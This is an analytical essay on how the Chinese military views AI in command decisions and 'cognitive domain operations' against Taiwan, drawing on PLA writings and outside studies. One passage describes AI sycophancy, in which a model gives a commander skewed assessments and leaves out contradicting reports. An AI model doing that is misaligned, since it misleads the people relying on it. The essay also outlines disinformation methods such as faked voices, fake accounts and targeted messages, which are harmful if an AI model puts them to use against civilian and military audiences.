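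The program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol did much to inspire these expectations. Kania reports that the PLA held high-level seminars on the match, and that one commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison overlooks the fact that both Go players see every stone and know the rules, while a commander has to guess at much of the enemy's position.

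The pressure to automate also varies with the task. Air defense and shipborne missile defense already rely heavily on automation because a crew may have only seconds to respond. A leader deciding whether to begin a campaign usually has days and gains little from deciding in milliseconds. The singularity that these PLA thinkers describe would therefore reach some parts of a war long before others, and might never reach the rest.

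Kania doubted that the PLA had a consensus on removing humans from decisions, and pointed to habits that could encourage or discourage it. PLA commanders tend to centralize authority and sometimes bypass intermediate headquarters to direct units, a practice known as "skip-echelon command". A leader who distrusts subordinates may welcome a machine that does their work, but may also refuse to give it authority, particularly in an army that answers to a party and fears losing control.

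### The human at the end of the chain

In print, the PLA firmly reserves decision authority for people. Yang Lan wrote in *PLA Daily* in October 2026 that people set the direction, machines run the projections, and people make the decision. Machines may filter data, compare plans and warn of risks, while people must set the goals, give final approval to plans and decide on major risks and the strategic tempo. Yang calls machine intelligence a tool that cannot replace human judgment or creativity.

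Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, measured how often *PLA Daily* states that a human commander has the last word when the PLA uses AI in operations. Lim collected more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026, selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control, and searched the full texts for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides". The number of articles containing this message rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number of articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513.

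Assertions of human authority thus grew from about 4.7 to 6.1 per hundred articles on AI. The increase is smaller relative to articles that link AI to command, which roughly tripled in number while the assertions grew 3.4-fold. The newspaper has kept repeating the message as its coverage expanded, but has not become much more insistent.

Lim cautions that a keyword search measures how often a framing appears, but cannot distinguish a developed argument from a stock phrase or reveal what officers privately believe. Lim reads the results as evidence of "institutional commitment", since nothing appears in the CMC's newspaper without authorization. A commitment expressed in a newspaper is still weaker than a regulation that specifies which commands a machine may issue.

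Other military writers would give machines a larger role. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science* in 2026 that the PLA should use algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in August. Zhu also wants AI to keep the PLA ahead in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. These aims cover both readings of intelligence dominance. A second article in the journal, by scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology, proposes a more modest role for AI, helping commanders process information and develop plans. InternetUA's summary does not specify which decisions Zhu would automate. Yuan Yun's group at the AMS had already accepted automated decisions for missile interception in 2019, but automating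 campaign decisions would contradict Yang's formula.

Purges have made the promise of human command harder to keep. On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 are now gone. The only remaining members are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Liu's post was still empty in August.

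Lim argues that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both come from Xi's need to control an army whose competence he does not fully trust. On this view, Xi removes commanders out of distrust and hopes that machines will compensate for the loss. The two trends fit together, but the evidence for a shared motive is circumstantial. The PLA was interested in AI before these purges, and Kania suggested in 2017 that AI might appeal to it as a way around weaknesses in its personnel. AI is also a poor substitute for the men Xi has removed, because a CMC member's work includes decisions that PLA authors reserve for people.

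Human decision-making is a weak safeguard if the machine gives people the answers they want to hear. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that a *PLA Daily* article of June 9, 2026, called this tendency a "severe threat". The article attributed it to training methods and human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and if they prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, even with plain errors. In a headquarters, such a model could produce distorted assessments and ignore alternatives to a choice the commander has already made.

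For example, a commander may believe that the enemy's reserve has left a city and ask the system to check. The system presents three reports that support this belief and leaves out two that contradict it. Now more confident, the commander approves the attack, and the record shows that a human made the final decision. An experienced officer might notice that reports were missing, but according to Lim, the PLA's high command has few such officers left.

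## Cognitive domain operations: acting on perception and will

Cognitive domain operations (认知域作战) succeed only if they change the minds of people such as voters, soldiers or presidents, whereas a side can win intelligence dominance, in the technical sense, without changing any minds on the losing side.

PLA writers commonly divide war into a physical, an information and a cognitive domain. An air strike on a bridge is in the physical domain, and jamming the radios of the troops guarding it is in the information domain. If the troops leave because they have read that their government has surrendered, the attacker has won in the cognitive domain. *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019) quotes Zeng Huafeng, a theorist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), who defined the cognitive domain as the area of feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs and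 values, where people reach decisions by reasoning. It includes morale, leadership, experience and public opinion.

Kazumi Naganuma (2025) surveyed later *PLA Daily* essays for the journal of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. In one of them, from October 2022, Liu Shuguang describes cognitive domain operations as a contest of consciousness and thought that goes on in both peace and war. An attacker selects, shapes and transmits information to influence judgments, change perceptions and win people over, and so turns the real situation to its advantage. Ideally, the enemy gives in without a fight or after a short one.

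The PLA has not published an official definition of cognitive domain operations, and China's 2019 white paper does not mention them. In his report to the party congress in October 2022, Xi called for a larger share of combat capabilities in new domains but did not name the cognitive domain. Four months later, a *PLA Daily* author wrote that the new domains included it.

### The three warfares

The PLA already had a vocabulary for influencing people, the "three warfares" (三战), which it developed in the early to mid-2000s. *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare*, a RAND report (Beauchamp-Mustafaga 2023), explains them using PLA textbooks and a 2011 PLA dictionary. Psychological warfare targets enemy decision-makers and troops. Public opinion warfare uses the media to influence the enemy's population and the rest of the world. Legal warfare uses law to justify China's actions and discredit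 the enemy's. In a blockade of Taiwan, for example, Beijing might publish a legal claim to inspect ships, release footage of empty Taiwanese supermarkets, and send messages to sailors' phones saying that their officers had fled.

No authoritative PLA text explains how cognitive domain operations relate to the three warfares. In 2020, Guo Yunfei, president of the PLA's Information Engineering University, treated cognitive domain operations as a continuation of psychological warfare and traced them back to the drums that ancient armies used to frighten their enemies. Others distinguish the two more sharply. *China and Cognitive Warfare*, from the Indian defense institute IDSA, summarizes a researcher at the civilian Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who argues that psychological warfare tries to break soldiers, whereas cognitive warfare tries to change how a whole country thinks.

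Older PLA books do not support that distinction. A 2006 textbook, *Science of Campaigns*, listed political leaders, ordinary soldiers, civilians and uninvolved countries as targets of psychological warfare. The AMS's 2001 *Science of Military Strategy* described "strategic psychological warfare" that continues in peacetime, targets the enemy's entire population and spreads through news, art and academic exchanges. The ambition to influence whole societies is therefore at least two decades old, though social media and AI have given PLA authors more reason to think it achievable.

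Cognitive domain operations also overlap with deception but are distinct from it. An inflatable tank that draws a guided missile deceives a sensor without necessarily changing what any person believes. If the tank also leads a general to expect an attack from the north, it has a cognitive effect as well. A broadcast of a real missile test may have a cognitive effect without deceiving anyone, by frightening the people of a city.

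### American doctrine and the fear of uprisings

Beauchamp-Mustafaga traces the concept of a cognitive domain to the United States. A 2001 Pentagon report to Congress placed it beside the physical and information domains. The report was about network-centric warfare, which uses networks to connect forces and speed up their decisions. The US military's 2006 manual on information operations called the cognitive domain the most important of the three. PLA writers adopted the idea with similar aims. Beauchamp-Mustafaga dates the first phase of PLA research to 2005, when writers were mostly interested in how commanders make decisions in wartime. Naganuma found a *PLA Daily* article from August 2003 that already discussed the cognitive domain and cited the American work. It divided cognitive advantage into advantages in perception, knowledge and psychology, which together support better decisions.

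Fear for the party's rule gave the concept a second meaning. After protesters in Iran used social media in 2009 and the Arab Spring followed, PLA authors concluded that Washington was using the internet to overthrow governments. The NDU's 2015 strategy textbook accused "some countries" of using Twitter and Facebook to launch "color revolutions", a series of popular uprisings in former Soviet republics and elsewhere. Zeng and a colleague, Shi Haiming, also attributed the collapse of the Soviet Union to a long American attack on its people's beliefs. In 2013 they proposed a doctrine of "national cognitive security" to protect China from the same fate.

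The theory of attack grew out of this theory of defense. By 2016 a PLA author writing in *China Military Science* was discussing enemy populations as peacetime targets. Many Chinese descriptions of what America supposedly does can therefore also serve as lists of methods for China to try, though the sequence does not show that the defensive fear was a pretext. A 2017 article by NUDT researchers warned against the infiltration of foreign concepts and, within a few lines, urged China to design and spread its own.

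### Mind superiority and the 2014 book

Many of these authors see mind superiority (制脑权), also translated as control of the brain, as the goal of cognitive domain operations. Zeng and Shi popularized the term with a 2014 book, *Mind Superiority: The Rules of War and National Security Strategy in the Global Media Age*. The RAND report suggests that they borrowed the concept from Lu Jixuan of the PLA's Nanjing Political Institute, who had published a book on cognitive domain operations in 2012.

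IDSA writes that the AMS published the 2014 book and presents it as setting out the PLA's strategy. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2019 article also names the academy's press as the publisher, but the 2023 report names PLA Press and gives its Chinese name. Both the article and the report say that Zeng and Shi, of NUDT, wrote the book. It is therefore not an AMS text, even if the academy's press published it.

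AMS researchers have written about the cognitive domain elsewhere. Chen Dongheng, whom IDSA places at the academy's institute for political work, argued in *PLA Daily* in April 2022 that command of cognition (制认知权) was an important support for victory. With two colleagues, Chen proposed the metaverse, a shared virtual world, as a future setting for cognitive warfare. The academy's staff did not, however, originate the best-known term in this debate.

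Zeng named four tactics for winning mind superiority: manipulating perception through propaganda, cutting people off from their historical memory, persuading elites to change how they think, and taking apart the symbols that hold a nation together. These would take years and would be hard to distinguish from ordinary social change. A government that saw young people losing interest in a national holiday, for example, could not easily tell whether a foreign army was responsible.

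### From message to decision

PLA specialists have a more practical procedure for shorter campaigns. The RAND report takes it from a 2016 book by Liao Dongsheng, a psychological warfare researcher whom it places at the AMS. The attacker collects information about the target, creates a message, delivers it, waits for the target to process it, and observes the result to adjust the next message.

Suppose an attacker targets a brigade defending a beach. It reads the soldiers' social media posts and learns that they distrust their commander, so it fakes a recording in which the commander plans to escape by helicopter and sends it to their group chats. The soldiers may or may not believe the recording, and Zeng considers this reaction the hardest step to control. The attacker then looks for signs of panic in their posts and tries again. This last step is not much easier, because if the brigade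 stops posting, its morale may have collapsed or an officer may have collected the phones.

*Science of Campaigns* makes a useful distinction between two kinds of psychological attack. One misleads commanders so that they make bad decisions. The other uses propaganda to destroy the troops' will to fight. A commander with excellent morale can still be deceived, and a well-informed soldier can still lose heart, so an attacker has to know which of the two it wants. The emphasis also changes as a conflict develops:

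| Phase | Main targets | Intended effect | Means that PLA authors discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | The public and elites, sometimes troops | Less trust in the government and its allies | Social media, news, cultural and academic exchanges, lasers to harass troops |
| Crisis | Political leaders | A decision not to fight | Threats chosen with the help of models of how leaders decide |
| Wartime | Commanders, troops and the public | Wrong orders, low morale, less support for the war | False messages, faked voices and video |

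PLA authors expect people to become more important targets as machines take over the fighting. In 2019 one wrote that unmanned warfare could bring an era of "zero casualties", in which destroying equipment would matter less and attacks would shift to the minds of leaders and civilians. This prediction is strange because a country whose soldiers are safe has less reason to lose the will to fight. The argument is stronger for leaders, because a few people still decide when to start and stop a war.

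### What AI and brain science would add

AI could improve every step of Liao's procedure except the target's own thinking. Software can sort through large amounts of data about a population, write messages for different groups, produce fake audio and video, and measure reactions. PLA researchers considered some of these uses before the tools were good enough. In 2011 several of them proposed imitating the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders to mislead an enemy. In June 2019 an article co-written by staff of Base 311, the PLA's only known operational unit dedicated to psychological warfare, recommended replacing manually run fake accounts with software that writes posts and chooses when to publish them.

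Language has been a practical obstacle. In 2017 a graduate student at the Nanjing Political Institute explained how to imitate Taiwanese vocabulary and sentence patterns on PTT, a popular Taiwanese message board, because readers quickly notice mainland phrasing. In 2018 engineers at Base 311 admitted that the PLA had done little research on the technology for operating on mainstream social networks, and asked for better language processing. Naganuma warned that generative AI could remove the language obstacle and make the operations considerably harder to counter. Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported in April 2026 that generative AI had produced the disputed messages it was tracking (Taipei Times, 2026).

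The most ambitious proposal is cognitive modeling, which means building a computer model of how a particular leader thinks to predict how that leader will respond to a threat. Like the scholars whom Rong and Hu cite, Beauchamp-Mustafaga fears that such predictions could make leaders overconfident. If an American president then did not respond as predicted, Beijing's next move would be hard to foresee. The RAND report could not establish whether the researchers who promise such predictions represent the PLA mainstream or are outsiders competing for money.

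PLA authors divide brain research into four kinds: understanding the brain, controlling it from outside, improving the performance of one's own people, and building better machines by copying it. Kania's *Minds at War* (2020) examined how the PLA hopes to gain a military advantage from cognitive science and biotechnology. The practical examples are more modest than the phrase "brain control" suggests. The PLA's Aerospace Engineering University and a civilian university developed a device that uses a brain-computer interface to train the visual perception of the PLA's own special operations troops, not to affect an enemy's thoughts. Naganuma also cites a 2021 *PLA Daily* article in which Mao Weihao doubted that brain technology would be ready for war any time soon.

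Other weapons in this literature affect the body. In 2020 Jin Canrong, a professor at Renmin University, reportedly claimed that Chinese troops had used microwaves to make Indian soldiers vomit and abandon two hilltops on the disputed border. The Indian army called the story baseless, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not confirm it. An Indian military official called the claim itself a psychological operation. This is plausible, because a rumor about such a weapon can frighten soldiers even if the weapon does not exist.

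### Pelosi's visit to Taiwan

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan on August 2 and 3, 2022, and the PLA began large exercises around the island on August 4. Naganuma uses the episode to test whether the PLA had begun to practice the cognitive domain operations its writers describe.

Taiwan's defense ministry counted 272 pieces of false information from the Chinese side between August 1 and midday on August 8. It sorted them into claims suggesting that unification by force was near, attacks on the government's authority, and messages meant to disturb the morale of troops and civilians. The ministry counted 31 before the exercises and 241 during them, a roughly fivefold rise in the daily rate. The share aimed at morale rose from about a fifth (6 of 31) to about half (124 of 241). The timing suggests coordination with the exercises, although a frightening military event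 also gives people who spread rumors independently more to write about.

The Taiwan FactCheck Center examined several cases. In one, an anonymous message board post claimed that Beijing would evacuate its citizens from Taiwan by August 8, and included a picture of a state television news program that had carried no such report. In another, someone altered a genuine filing and added an executive's signature to make it appear that a Taiwanese agency had paid an American lobbying firm about $3 million to arrange the visit.

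In one case the source was the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for Taiwan. On August 6 it published a photograph of a Chinese sailor watching a Taiwanese frigate through binoculars, apparently just off the coast. The FactCheck Center found signs that someone had combined or edited images, and Taiwan's navy called the scene false. Naganuma infers that the command wanted to intimidate the public and make Taiwan's forces look helpless.

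Naganuma concludes that cognitive domain operations have moved from theory to practice. The photograph is evidence that the PLA has done this on a small scale. The other cases fit the theory equally well, but most of the senders were anonymous, so they could have been working for the PLA, another Chinese agency or a contractor, or acting on their own. The study does not measure effects. It reports no survey showing that Taiwanese trusted their armed forces less after seeing the photograph, and no sign that any official changed a decision. Some of the material contained mainland phrasing that revealed its origin.

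Attribution was already difficult before the Pelosi visit. After Taiwan's local elections in November 2018, anonymous Taiwanese officials blamed the PLA's former Strategic Support Force for an online campaign, while outside researchers suggested that the party's propaganda and united front departments, or private companies, could have been involved. Other investigations have led to China's police, and Naganuma describes Spamouflage, a large network of fake accounts that attacked Hong Kong's protesters, as mainly the work of the Ministry of Public Security.

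### Taiwan's figures

The National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, publishes an annual count of what it considers Chinese disinformation. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Taipei Times (2025), and those for 2025 from the Taipei Times (2026) and Focus Taiwan (2026):

| Year | Suspicious or fake accounts | Pieces of disputed or false content |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16,555 | 1.329 million |
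| 2024 | 28,216 | 2.159 million |
| 2025 | 45,590 | More than 2.314 million |

In 2025 the number of accounts rose by 62 percent, but content rose by only about 7 percent. China may have spread its work over more accounts to avoid detection, or the bureau may have become better at finding them. The bureau attributes the activity to the party, the government, the military and private companies together, so the total does not measure PLA operations alone. The bureau found that Chinese technology and marketing firms had built fake news sites and managed accounts.

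The figures also measure how much activity there is, not how much it influences people. One rumor that sets off a bank run has more effect than a million posts that nobody reads. The bureau has reason to take the threat seriously, but it also has an institutional interest in appearing to do so. Still, two large annual increases in accounts make it hard to argue that the activity is imaginary or declining.

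### Mass persuasion or control of leaders

Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, examined about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Their authors expected AI to change war in four main areas: cognitive domain operations, battlefield awareness, military decision-making and unmanned weapons. They also discussed the technology's limits, including unreliable data, loss of human control and unintended escalation.

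In 2022, Takagi put control of an enemy's will at the center of intelligentized warfare. By March 2026, Takagi judged in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* that intimidating elites and directly manipulating senior decision-makers remained "largely theoretical". In the essays from 2023 and 2024 that Takagi read, practical uses of AI dominated, and discussions of cognitive operations were mostly about mass persuasion. This matches the evidence from Taiwan, where there is plenty of propaganda but no known case of the PLA controlling a leader.

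*Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga 2026) describes an article from the March 2025 issue of *Military Art*, a PLA journal that the CMC oversees and that circulates only within restricted military channels. The article proposes capturing Taipei through "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare" (大型城市全域失能战). To end the population's will to fight, the PLA would cut the city off from outside help, limit its ability to support operations, break its operational system, destroy the cohesion of its people and prevent it from recovering.

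Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga stress that the plan is not yet doctrine. It still deserves more weight than an ordinary newspaper essay, because officers wrote it for other officers and had little reason to impress foreigners. The plan combines persuasion with blockade and bombardment, which the PLA can already carry out to some degree, and it does not require brain science or a perfect model of Taiwan's president. Bombardment has often failed to break a city's will, as in London in 1940 and 1941, and the officers' confidence that it would work in Taipei may be mistaken.

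The US Department of War has concluded that Beijing "almost certainly" regards cognitive domain operations as a key part of its pressure on Taiwan, according to a passage quoted in DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* (2026). Most public American wargames concentrate on missiles, ships and aircraft, and surveys of Taiwan's will to fight ask people in peacetime to imagine a war. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga want analysts to start modeling how simultaneous cognitive and physical attacks would affect Taiwan's will to fight.
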